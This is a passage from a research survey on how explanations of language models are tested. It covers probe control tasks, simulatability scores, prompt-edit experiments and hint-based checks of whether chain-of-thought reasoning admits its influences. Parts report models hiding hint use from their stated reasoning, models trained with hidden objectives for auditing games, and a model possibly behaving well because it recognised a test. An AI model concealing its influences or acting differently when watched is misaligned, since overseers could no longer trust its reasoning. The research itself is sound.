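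Korznikov and colleagues also trained four kinds of autoencoder on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, so they could check which features each one found. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, all four accounted for 71% of the variation in the activations. Three of them found only 7% to 9% of the features, and the best found 43%. An autoencoder can therefore reproduce activations well using features other than the ones that produced them.

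### Control tasks for probes

Researchers had already found with probes that an explainer can learn too much. If a probe can classify a word as a noun or a verb from its activation, the activation may have contained that information in a usable form, or the probe may have learned to compute it.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed giving the same probe a meaningless job. In their *control task*, each word gets a random label and keeps it wherever it occurs, so "love" might always be a 7. No language model can have learned these labels, so any success belongs to the probe. They call the difference the probe's *selectivity*:

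selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A related control keeps the model's weights and randomizes the labels the probe is trained to predict. On parts of speech, linear probes were about as accurate as small neural networks but more selective, meaning that their accuracy fell further when the labels were random. This is a reason to trust the linear probes more.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, agree that probes need a baseline but think the control task is too unlike language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the context, but the control task always gives it the same label, so the best strategy is to memorise the vocabulary. A probe that is bad at memorising could still work out parts of speech on its own, and its selectivity would then be higher than it should be.

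*Probing via Prompting* (2022) ran into the opposite problem. Its probe scored 74.48% on the control task, 19.80 points below its score for parts of speech. This gap made it the least selective of the probes compared, although the paper's other tests suggested it was the most selective. The paper's explanation is that the activations record the identity of the current word, which is enough to look up the word's random label. Random Pythia models produced readable features in the same way.

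In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) instead measure how short a message could convey the labels to someone who has the activations. This measure counts the effort of learning the labels as well as the final accuracy, so a probe that has to memorise random labels needs a long message even if it ends up getting them right.

Control tasks are still in use, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on models' internal mechanisms, covers them as part of probing. The better versions are now designed to detect a specific shortcut a probe could take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether inserting an activation from a model's written-out reasoning would let the model solve a task. Insertions from early in the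 reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting where in the reasoning an activation came from.

One control shuffles the real labels only among activations from the same position. This keeps position as informative as before but removes anything else the probe was using. All 50 probes in the main experiments beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. Position alone therefore doesn't explain the probes' performance, though the control doesn't rule out every other shortcut.

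### How much a pass is worth

Failing one of these controls is damaging, provided the control removed the right thing. If a verbalizer's output includes facts that the target model never learned, those facts cannot have come from the target. If a text-only baseline scores as well as the verbalizer, that is stronger evidence against the benchmark than against the verbalizer. A high description score for a random model is mainly evidence that the score is unreliable.

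Passing a control shows only that the explanation depends on the model. Suppose a program adds up all of a network's weights, uses the total to seed a random number generator, and draws a random heat map. Scrambling any layer or retraining on shuffled labels gives a completely different map, so the program passes both of Adebayo and colleagues' tests more decisively than any real method, even though its maps are worthless. A method that computed the gradient correctly and then reversed every sign would also pass, while presenting evidence against an answer as evidence for it.

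If an explanation's maps change when the model's weights are scrambled, the maps depend on the weights. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* goes further, taking the low similarity between its maps before and after scrambling as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. Testing whether those regions matter requires changing them and watching the output. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also calls beating a random network a low bar, partly because several incompatible explanations can all do so for the same model.

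The verbalizers in *Activation Oracles* show that answers can depend on a model's activations and still be mostly wrong. On the shuffled people, the open models were right only 14% of the time, though that is probably better than they could have done without the target's activations. Karvonen and colleagues note that their verbalizers often answer even when their confidence is low, and the wording of those answers doesn't show it.

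## Tests of whether an explanation helps predict the model

A heat map can depend on a model's weights and still be worthless, so one stricter test of an explanation is whether it helps an observer predict what the model does. If a classifier called a review positive because of the word "best", someone who reads that explanation should expect a different verdict when "best" is removed. A model is *simulatable* to the extent that an observer can predict its outputs, and researchers score an explanation by how much it improves those predictions.

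In forward simulation, the simulator predicts the answer being explained. Researchers also use *counterfactual simulation*, in which the simulator sees the input, the model's answer and the explanation, then predicts the model's answer to an altered input.

### Why the simulator's accuracy misleads

A simulator can do well at forward simulation without learning anything from the explanation. The input alone may be enough, since most classifiers will label "A boy is sleeping" as a contradiction of "A boy kicks a ball across a field". The explanation may also give away the answer, which is called *label leakage*. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduces a score that corrects for both.

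Their simulator predicts the model's answer to each example *i* three times. Let aᵢ be 1 if it is right when it has both the input and the explanation, and 0 if it is wrong. Let bᵢ be the same for the input alone, and kᵢ the same for the explanation alone. An explanation leaks if kᵢ = 1. The leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) is then:

LAS₀ = average of (aᵢ − bᵢ) over the examples with kᵢ = 0

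LAS₁ = average of (aᵢ − bᵢ) over the examples with kᵢ = 1

LAS = ½ (LAS₀ + LAS₁)

Subtracting bᵢ removes the credit for answers that were obvious from the input. Averaging the two groups separately stops the leaking explanations from dominating the score because there are more of them. Take ten invented cases:

| | Cases | Correct from input alone | Correct with explanation | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
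| Leaking | 8 | 6 | 8 | 2/8 = +0.25 |
| Not leaking | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1/2 = −0.50 |
| All | 10 | 7 | 8 | 1/10 = +0.10 |

LAS is ½ (0.25 − 0.50) = −0.125, although the raw gain of +0.10 makes the explanations seem helpful. LAS is negative because the explanations that didn't give away the answer made the simulator less accurate.

Hase and colleagues don't consider leakage a fault. They estimate that about 85% of people's explanations leak in CoS-E and 97% in e-SNLI, which makes sense, since a good reason for an answer usually points to that answer. But with 97% leaking, weighting the leaking and non-leaking groups equally would let only about 300 of e-SNLI's roughly 10,000 test pairs determine half the score.

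### Scores for people's and models' explanations

Hase and colleagues built four systems from T5, a language model. Two used one network to write explanations and another to read them and choose the answer, while the other two used a single network for both jobs. Within each pair, one system wrote its explanations for a given answer, and the other wrote them from the input alone. CAGE's reasoning setting and the self-rationalising design of Camburu and colleagues are two of these four combinations.

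The simulator was also a T5 model. During training, the researchers randomly hid either the input or the explanation, so that it would learn to use both. LAS is in percentage points here, and accuracy is the simulator's accuracy with both the input and the explanation:

| Explanations | LAS, e-SNLI | Accuracy, e-SNLI | LAS, CoS-E | Accuracy, CoS-E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 4.31 | 98.36 | 14.73 | 90.11 |
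| Separate networks, answer given | 6.74 | 99.84 | 10.32 | 88.53 |
| Separate networks, input only | 0.55 | 93.87 | 3.76 | 82.21 |
| One network, answer given | 4.34 | 99.97 | −1.31 | 92.31 |
| One network, input only | −15.83 | 93.72 | −7.07 | 81.05 |

The single network that generated explanations from the input and the answer would rank first on both datasets by accuracy alone, but its LAS on CoS-E is indistinguishable from zero. The single network that used only the input did worst, because its explanations tended to mislead the simulator when they didn't leak the answer.

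Hase and colleagues describe the best system's scores as roughly human-level, but the comparison is a little odd because, for people's explanations, the simulator had to predict the label people gave rather than a model's output. The top row therefore shows that people's explanations help predict people's answers, but not that they would help predict a model's.

Three of the researchers then did the simulator's task on 600 examples. Their judgments matched T5's results in 78% of cases on whether an explanation leaked, and in 59% on whether it helped, hurt or made no difference. Of the 159 explanations that had helped T5, 104 made no difference to the researchers, often because the researchers could already tell the answer from the input. T5 was also better than people at predicting models, while people were better at predicting other people. A model can stand in for a human simulator when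 comparing whole systems, but its result for a single explanation is not very reliable.

The researchers also tried training explanations to be useful to a simulator. They trained the explaining model and the simulator together, in a game with this reward for the explaining model:

reward = α p(ŷ | x, ê) − (1 − α) p(ŷ | ê)

Here ŷ is the model's answer, x the input and ê the explanation, and each p is the probability the simulator gives to that answer. The first term rewards explanations that help the simulator, and the second penalises those that give the answer away by themselves. This version used reinforcement learning, which proved unstable. Training on a similar objective by gradient descent worked better. For the single network that knew the answer, it cut leakage on CoS-E from 85.58% to 75.21% and raised LAS from −1.31 to 3.08. But only one of this method's four changes in LAS was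 statistically significant, and it was for the worst system, which rose from −15.83 to −10.08 on e-SNLI. Hase and colleagues also warn that models trained together may drift towards explanations that work for each other but not for people.

### What readers' ratings miss

Crowdworkers rated a sample of the same explanations on a five-point scale, and their ratings didn't track LAS. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the simulator could get the answer from the explanation alone.

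Kunz, Jirénius and colleagues (2022), in *Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility*, found a similar gap between how highly people rate explanations and how useful they are to a model. They trained one GPT-2 model only to write explanations and another to choose labels as well. Three of the researchers rated 200 explanations from each model for questions in ECQA, the more careful successor to CoS-E. A BERT classifier trained on explanations from the same source then used the explanations to answer the questions.

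| | Model that only explains | Model that also chooses labels |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation supports the label | 51.3% | 32.0% |
| Explanation is factually correct | 44.3% | 33.3% |
| Explanation gives valid reasoning | 28.5% | 10.7% |
| BERT's accuracy with the explanations | 46.0% | 46.8% |

Without explanations, BERT got 33.8%, so the explanations with far worse ratings helped it as much as the better-rated ones. One question asked how an archaeologist felt on seeing artifacts he knew were fake, and "painful memories" was a wrong option. The better-rated model wrote, "Painful memories is not a feeling." The other wrote that a person in fear of being embarrassed is called a bad person. This is nonsense, but Kunz and colleagues suggest that words like "embarrassed" may have given BERT a hint about the other options, though they didn't test this.

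This study measured whether explanations helped BERT find the *correct* answer, not whether they helped predict another model's answer. The result is therefore a reason to distrust ratings, but it doesn't bear directly on faithfulness. It also doesn't show that explanations help in general, since BERT did better on e-SNLI with no explanations (89.8%) than with either model's (86.6% and 86.3%).

### Predicting answers to other questions

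If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader should expect it to say that penguins can fly too. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) built a test on expectations like this one. The test reduces leakage because the simulator has to predict the answer to a different question from the one the model explained.

In the main example, someone asks GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca. GPT-4 answers yes, and explains that a BLT contains bacon and that people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork for religious reasons. But when asked whether it is hard to find pork belly in Casablanca, GPT-4 answers no. The explanation was coherent and factually sound, but a reader who relied on it would have predicted a yes to the second question.

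For each explanation, Chen and colleagues had language models write up to ten related questions. A simulator then inferred from the explanation how the model would answer each one, or judged that the explanation implied no answer. Write C* for the questions with an implied answer, h(x′) for the answer implied for question x′, and o(x′) for what the model actually says. The two measures are:

precision = share of questions in C* for which h(x′) = o(x′)

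generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of questions in C*

If an explanation implies answers to eight of ten questions and the model gives the implied answer to six of those eight, the explanation's precision is 0.75. Generality is higher when the explanation has implications for more varied questions. For example, "Humans do not consume meat" is more general than "Muslims do not consume pork". Precision and generality were unrelated in practice, so a general explanation can easily have low precision.

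The models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both long superseded. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning, precision ranged from 76.8% to 83.9%, where guessing would give about 50%. Precision did not clearly differ between models that wrote their reasoning before answering and models that explained the answer afterwards. To check the test, the researchers made models argue for the answer they had rejected, and precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%.

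An explanation's precision had almost no correlation with how plausible people found it (0.012), although raters' plausibility scores correlated with one another at 0.388. Chen and colleagues conclude that training models to write explanations people approve of may not make the explanations more useful for predicting the model's behavior.

The test has no baseline, so a precision of 80% could mean that the explanations are informative, or that people can predict 80% of GPT-4's answers to such questions without them. The questions may also test the model's factual knowledge more than its reasoning. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea, and explains that a hummingbird weighs two grams and a pea one. To predict whether it will answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, people also need to know what weight it would give for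 a dollar bill.

### Self-explanations from recent models

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, dealt with both problems. They took records from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and staff turnover, and asked 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, for a yes-or-no judgment and an explanation. The altered input was usually another real record that differed in at most two features, such as a patient's age and cholesterol. Five other models predicted the new answer, once with the explanation and once with only the original question and answer. The *normalised simulatability gain* (NSG) is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

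NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.05%, so the NSG is 9.55 / 27.5, or about 35%. The NSG was positive for all 18 models and ranged from 11% to 36.5%.

This is good evidence that the explanations help, but would any sensible explanation have helped? To find out, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. They did this for the three best models in each family:

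| Model family | NSG, own explanation | NSG, another family's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Mayne and colleagues emphasise that a model's own explanation always helped prediction more than a substitute did, and the differences are statistically significant. But the right-hand column matters at least as much, because it shows that the substitutes, which depended on the target model only through its answer, still delivered 88% to 95% of the gain. Most of what the predictors learned was therefore not specific to the model they were predicting.

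Part of the gain probably comes from correcting the predictors' tendency to predict too many changes in the target model's answer. When the answer had stayed the same, one predictor, gpt-oss-20b, wrongly predicted a change 35.4% of the time without the explanation and 18.2% with it. Almost any argument for the original answer might have reduced these errors. Stronger predictors had less of this bias and gained only about 5 points of accuracy, compared with 11 or 12 for the weaker ones.

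In some cases, though, the source of the explanation clearly mattered. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a certain employee would leave. GPT-5.2's explanation focused on how recently the person had joined, while Claude's cited low pay, a junior post, age and education. For a similar employee with more education and a longer time at the company, the two models disagreed. All five predictors correctly predicted each model's answer for this second employee when they had that model's own explanation, and got it wrong when they had the other model's. A model-independent explanation couldn't produce this difference.

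Between about 6% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. For example, in a dilemma about a self-driving car, GPT-5.2 let the car continue and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. But it swerved when the sexes were swapped. Moral dilemmas had the lowest average NSG of the seven datasets, 6%, and Gemma 3's explanations made predictions on them worse.

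Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, returned to StrategyQA with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3, and found that explanations helped both people and language models predict the answers. The size of the gain depended heavily on how they altered the questions, for example by replacing "all" with "some" or a word with its synonym. On average, explanations raised a weaker judge's accuracy by about 31 points and a stronger one's by about 15. However, the judges could decline to guess, and the weaker judge's accuracy without explanations was only 40.5% on one kind of question, so some of its gain may have come from guessing more often.

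A model can also explain its answer by proposing an edit to the input that would change the answer. Running the model on the edited input tests the explanation directly, without a simulator. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models are better at proposing such edits. When the prompt guided the models with rationales, their edits were smaller and closer to what people would pick out, but less likely to change the answer.

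### Prompt edits and behaviour in real conversations

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) wanted to test explanations of odd behaviour in real chatbot conversations, which are messier than medical records or yes-or-no questions. Nobody knows the causes of this behaviour in advance, so they built CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), a system that finds odd behaviour and experiments on the prompt until it has isolated a cause.

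In one conversation, a user asked Gemma 3 to explain a script with a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 11. Gemma said 2 to 9, and made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 attempts. When CHIVE changed only the parameter names, to "a" and "b", Gemma made it in 1 of 30, so the names "max" and "min" had evidently suggested a range.

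CHIVE first runs the target model 30 times on each of several thousand prompts, mostly from a public collection of chatbot conversations. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses, flags anything unexpected and writes a yes-or-no question for detecting it. Opus then tries 10 to 15 edits to the prompt. After each edit, the target model answers 30 more times, and another model applies the yes-or-no question to each response. A judge then scores how well the experiments support the proposed explanation, and the researchers discard the weaker investigations. Each investigation costs about $1.90.

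Many of the resulting explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong, so Karvonen and colleagues don't treat them as correct and instead test predictors on claims about single edits. Each claim states that an edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They count a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and leave out the rest. The false claims are still plausible, since each is a hypothesis that Opus selected for testing. Further filters remove vague causes, results that don't repeat and edits that changed several things at once, leaving 1,294 claims for Gemma 3.

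### Whether interpretability tools help

The predictor in the main experiment, Claude Opus 4.8, read the conversation and a claim and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some runs, it could also make up to five calls to a tool that reads the target model's activations. There were three of these tools:

- An *activation oracle* is a verbalizer that answers questions about the activations from a stretch of text.
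- A *natural-language autoencoder* describes the activation at a chosen token, in words from which another model can rebuild it.
- A sparse autoencoder lists the most active features at a token, each with a short description.

The predictor couldn't edit the prompt or the activations, because that would have amounted to running the experiment. The scores below are the chance that a predictor ranks a true claim above a false one, so 0.5 is guessing:

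| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor, and two made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. The result was the same for a second target model, Qwen3-8B, and when the target reasoned in writing before it answered. Neither changing the number of tool calls nor having Claude Fable 5 spend a night improving the prompts made a difference. All four researchers had also worked on activation oracles, so the negative result did not come from a rival group.

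The predictor did make some use of the tools. In one successful case, Gemma had wrongly explained a piece of code from a decompiler, a program that reconstructs source code, as a trick to prevent compiler optimisation. The autoencoder's descriptions repeated that phrase and never mentioned decompilers. The predictor correctly inferred that Gemma had memorised the association and would make the same mistake without the surrounding context.

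In one failure, Gemma used the name "xqc" for a streaming channel that the user never mentioned. It had copied the name from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, and xQc is one, so the predictor wrongly predicted that changing the default wouldn't matter.

The tools' outputs usually mention both what the edit changes and the behaviour, but almost never that one causes the other. Karvonen and colleagues think this is why the tools fail. In a sample of 479 true claims, the natural-language autoencoder's output stated the causal link for three. Weaker hints appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but they added almost nothing to what the predictor could work out from the conversation. The tools also tended to make the predictor more likely to expect no effect. With the natural-language autoencoder, the predictor's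 accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones.

These tools have done better in *auditing games*, in which researchers train a model to have a hidden quirk, such as a secret objective, and an auditor tries to discover it. Karvonen and colleagues cite several studies in which such tools clearly helped the auditor. Their explanation for the difference is that training a quirk into a model leaves something in its activations that isn't in the conversation. For example, when a model is keeping a word secret, an auditor can look for a concept that is active as the model begins its reply but appears nowhere in the text. The cause of the randomNum error is already visible in the text, so a tool that reports activity related to "max" gives the predictor no new information.

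This explanation fits both sets of results, but it leaves open why the tools miss the connection. Today's tools may fail to bring out a connection that is in the activations, or the connection may not be there. If it isn't, finding it would require studying the weights or the circuits that link one activation to another. Nobody knows how high a perfect tool would score, since some effects may be impossible to predict without trying the edit.

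Others have argued that such tools are better for suggesting hypotheses than for choosing between them. Karvonen and colleagues checked this on four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had revealed the cause of a strange behaviour. They gave two Claude models trained before the cases were published only a description of each behaviour. On every case, the models named the published cause within their first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. Four cases is a small sample, but the result suggests that coming up with the right hypothesis is often easier than picking it out from the alternatives.

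The target models' own explanations did no better than the tools. Without special training, they gave no uplift to any of five simulators, whether the target was Qwen3-8B or the much larger Qwen3.5-397B. Training the models on CHIVE's explanations helped weak simulators but misled strong ones, because the models then made confident, specific claims that were often wrong. (Training them to judge single claims worked better, although another model trained on the same claims did equally well.)

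Mayne and colleagues' positive result is consistent with this because the tasks are so different. An employee's record has about a dozen features, so an explanation that names three or four of them has a good chance of covering the one that changes. The cause of an odd reply to a long prompt could be almost anything. In one case, Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and always included *Phineas and Ferb*, reasoning that it was a big hit. The model picked the show all 30 times when it was first in the list, but only 4 of 30 times when it was last.

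### Predicting behaviour without describing the computation

All of these tests are limited because a theory can predict a model's behavior well without describing what the model computes. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) quotes the philosopher Carl Craver, who points out that two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can reproduce people's skill at multiplication, "but that is not how most humans multiply". An explanation of human multiplication as the sliding of such sticks would still predict people's answers very well.

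*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) turns this into an argument about models of natural phenomena. Two models can both reproduce a phenomenon's inputs and outputs perfectly even if only one of them shares its internal structure. Evidence drawn only from inputs and outputs supports both models equally, so it can't justify believing that the one with the matching structure is right about it, even though it is. The argument also applies when the phenomenon is a language model and an explanation takes the place of the scientific model.

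Mayne and colleagues adopt the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model on related inputs, and they treat the gain in prediction as a measure of faithfulness. Their own experiment shows that this measure is too generous, because an explanation from a different model, which had no access to the target's computation, scored nearly as well as the target's own. Karvonen and colleagues more carefully define an explanation as a testable claim about behaviour, not an account of the internal computation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) likewise describes simulatability as a move away from internal faithfulness and towards usefulness.

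The objection is weaker in practice than in principle, because different computations usually give different answers on some inputs. The comparing classifier and the keyword classifier do so once the premise changes. Even the marked sticks can be identified by their answers on large numbers, which are accurate to only about three digits. Every well-chosen edit rules out some explanations, so an explanation that survives many edits has been seriously tested.

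But these edits don't show how Gemma computed its answer. CHIVE's report on the randomNum error claims that the names "max" and "min" create an expectation that *overrides* Gemma's own mathematical reasoning. The experiments show that the names matter, but not that Gemma had worked out the right range internally before the expectation overrode it. Gemma might instead have recalled a familiar description of functions with those parameter names, without ever working out the range. Under either account, renaming the parameters should remove the error.

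A programmer who only wants to avoid the error can ignore this distinction and rename the parameters. The distinction matters more when nobody can run a clean experiment. Karvonen and colleagues describe a model that may have behaved well because it recognised that it was being tested, though its output didn't mention this. An explanation of that behaviour is a claim about what happened inside the model, and successful predictions about other prompts would only weakly support it.

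An explanation can also be faithful without helping with prediction. A natural-language autoencoder could describe an activation accurately but add nothing to a conversation that the predictor has already read. CHIVE's result counts against using these tools to find the causes of ordinary behaviour, but checking whether they describe activations accurately would require a test on the activations themselves.

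## Tests of whether the answer and the explanation share a computation

A self-rationalising model answers and explains with the same weights, so its explanations could reflect how it reached its answers, but nothing in its training requires that. Researchers have tested this by disturbing such models, for instance by adding noise to the input or changing a word, and checking whether the answer and the explanation change together. If only one changes, they probably come from separate processes.

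### Adding noise and removing words

Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) developed two tests of this kind in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*. They first considered the design that Camburu and colleagues had tried, in which a second network answers from the explanation alone. However, explanations often leave out information in the question. Even with annotators' explanations, the second network got only 68.6% on the five-choice CoS-E questions, compared with 80.8% when it could also read the question. They therefore turned to self-rationalising models, training T5-Base, a language model with 220 million parameters, to write a label and then an explanation on e-SNLI and both versions of CoS-E.

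Their test of *robustness equivalence* adds random noise to the embedding of every input token and increases the variance in steps. It tracks how many labels change and how useful the explanations remain, measured by how much they improve another T5 model's accuracy on the task. A model fails if its labels stay stable while its explanations lose their usefulness, or the reverse.

One CoS-E question asks what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends. Up to a variance of 15, the model answered "have fun" and gave sensible explanations. At 20 it produced no valid answer, and the explanation was "a hamburger is a hamburger". The averages for the three-choice questions followed the same pattern, with accuracy falling most steeply between 15 and 20 and explanations least useful at 20. Wiegreffe and colleagues found similar agreement on the other two datasets.

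This is weak evidence, because strong noise makes the input unreadable for any purpose. Two unrelated networks, one for labels and one for explanations, would also fail with enough noise, perhaps at about the same level. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, add that the test has only a loose threshold for how similar the two declines must be.

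The other test, *feature-importance agreement*, measures whether the same input words matter for both the label and the explanation. Wiegreffe and colleagues used gradients to rank the input tokens by importance, once for each output. They masked the top 10%, 20% or 30% of tokens in one ranking, retrained the model on the masked texts and measured how much the other output worsened. It worsened more than when they masked random tokens, in both directions and on all three datasets. Retraining complicates the result, since some words would matter to almost any model that learns the task.

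The invented classifier that answers "contradiction" whenever it sees "sleeping" could do quite well on these tests. Suppose it also writes its own explanation, "A boy cannot kick a ball while sleeping." Removing "sleeping" would damage both the verdict and the explanation, but the explanation would still misdescribe the classifier, which ignores the ball. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore call both properties necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

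Sia, Belyy and colleagues (2022), in *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI*, object that a measure of association rewards any explainer whose sentences change with the label. They tested this by withholding information from an explanation generator. The association score was 0.788 when the generator had the premise, the hypothesis and the label, and 0.630 when it had only the label. The measure did penalise the poorer explanations, but 0.630 is still fairly high for explanations generated without the premise or hypothesis.

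### Inserting words and rebuilding inputs

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, inserted words into the input to find ones that changed a model's answer, then checked whether the new explanation mentioned them. In one example, the premise describes a man in a black suit playing in an orchestra, and the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit." The model answered "neutral", explaining that not all men are tall. When the researchers inserted "blue" before "suit", the answer reasonably changed to "contradiction", but the explanation became "A man is not a tall person." They counted this explanation as unfaithful because it left out "blue", the word that had changed the answer.

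To find such words, they trained an editing model to suggest insertions that fit a different label, and also tried random adjectives and adverbs. They tested four T5-Base systems on e-SNLI, CoS-E and ComVE, a task in which the model has to pick which of two sentences goes against common sense. The ranges below cover all four systems:

| Dataset | An insertion changed the answer | Of these, the explanation left it out | Share of all test examples |
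|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 61–67% | 49–58% | 31–37% |
| CoS-E | 57–67% | 82–88% | 49–59% |
| ComVE | 58–63% | 74–84% | 43–52% |

Two of the four systems used one network for both the answer and the explanation, as did the model Wiegreffe and colleagues tested. For these two, about a third of the explanations failed the test on e-SNLI and half failed on CoS-E. Models with very similar designs can therefore pass the noise and masking tests but do badly on this one.

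Some of these failures may not mean that the explanation is unfaithful, because an explanation doesn't have to list every influence, and an inserted word can shift the model's attention to a different part of the text. Some insertions were also close to nonsense, such as "a semi-formal drummer". A model can also pass without its explanations being faithful. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria, 2024) points out that a model that copies the whole input into its explanation will always mention the inserted word. A model also passes when no insertion changes its answer, which shows only that the answer is stable.

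Atanasova and colleagues' other test builds a new input from the reasons in the explanation. If those reasons were enough for the original answer, the model should give the same answer again. For ComVE, they replaced the sensible sentence with the explanation. One model, asked whether "Giraffes have long necks" or "Monkeys have long necks" was absurd, correctly picked the second and explained, "Monkeys have short necks." When that explanation replaced the giraffe sentence, the model called the explanation absurd and explained that monkeys have long necks.

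This happened for 23% to 40% of ComVE examples, depending on the system. On e-SNLI, the researchers could rebuild an input only when the explanation followed a familiar template, which covered 39% to 45% of examples. Explanations failed in 8% to 10% of all e-SNLI examples, or about a fifth of those they could rebuild. (The paper's text gives a maximum of 14%, which doesn't match its table.) They found no way to rebuild inputs for CoS-E.

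A rebuilt input can look very different from the original, and the phrasing of an explanation may suggest a label. Sia and colleagues partly avoid these problems by changing only part of the original hypothesis. If a model says that "Three women are at a bar" contradicts the premise because two women are not three, it should accept "Two women are at a bar".

### Whether models admit using hints

Hint experiments apply the same idea to models that write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. The researcher adds a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a statement that a professor thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint evidently influenced it, and a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint. Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023 with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. Some of their prompts suggested an answer, and others contained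 worked examples in which the answer was always A. The models rarely mentioned these influences.

Models trained to reason at length did better, though not consistently. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), Chua and Evans found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the hint in 0% to 59% of the answers it had switched, depending on the type of hint. The range was 0% to 7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not trained to reason at length. Later that year, Chen, Benton and colleagues tested six types of hint and reported average rates of 39% for DeepSeek-R1 and 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They also trained models in a way that made them exploit hints more often, and the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

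*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight reasoning models, using hints that pointed to a wrong answer. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, admission rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Rates also varied by type of hint. Models admitted relying on improperly obtained information 79.4% of the time, but being swayed by an appeal to consistency only 35.5%.

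These rates look like a big improvement on 2025, but they depend heavily on who decides what counts as an admission. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, scored the same 10,276 switched answers in three ways:

| Method of scoring | All hints | Hints giving someone's opinion | DeepSeek-R1, all hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| A list of 38 phrase patterns | 74.4% | 96.8% | 91.6% |
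| The patterns, then a panel of three language models | 82.6% | 97.3% | 94.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, judging whether the hint was a reason | 69.7% | 53.9% | 74.8% |

When someone's opinion had swayed a model, its reasoning almost always mentioned the opinion, but according to the Claude judge it presented the opinion as a reason only about half the time. The choice of method also changed the ranking of the models, with Qwen3.5-27B coming first with the panel and seventh with Claude. DeepSeek-R1's rise from 39% in one study to 75% or 95% in another is therefore not evidence that the model improved. *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, a 2026 study of medical reasoning in closed models, treats the number of admissions found by phrase patterns as a lower bound, because patterns miss subtle wording. Young's comparison shows that patterns can also overcount, by counting a passing mention as an admission.

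Young also found keywords related to the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers, and took this to mean that models suppress what they know. That conclusion seems too strong, because a final answer is usually a short summary that leaves out most of the reasoning. Keywords are also a crude measure. The list in *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) includes "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which can easily appear in reasoning about a science question with no hint.

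### Training models to admit it

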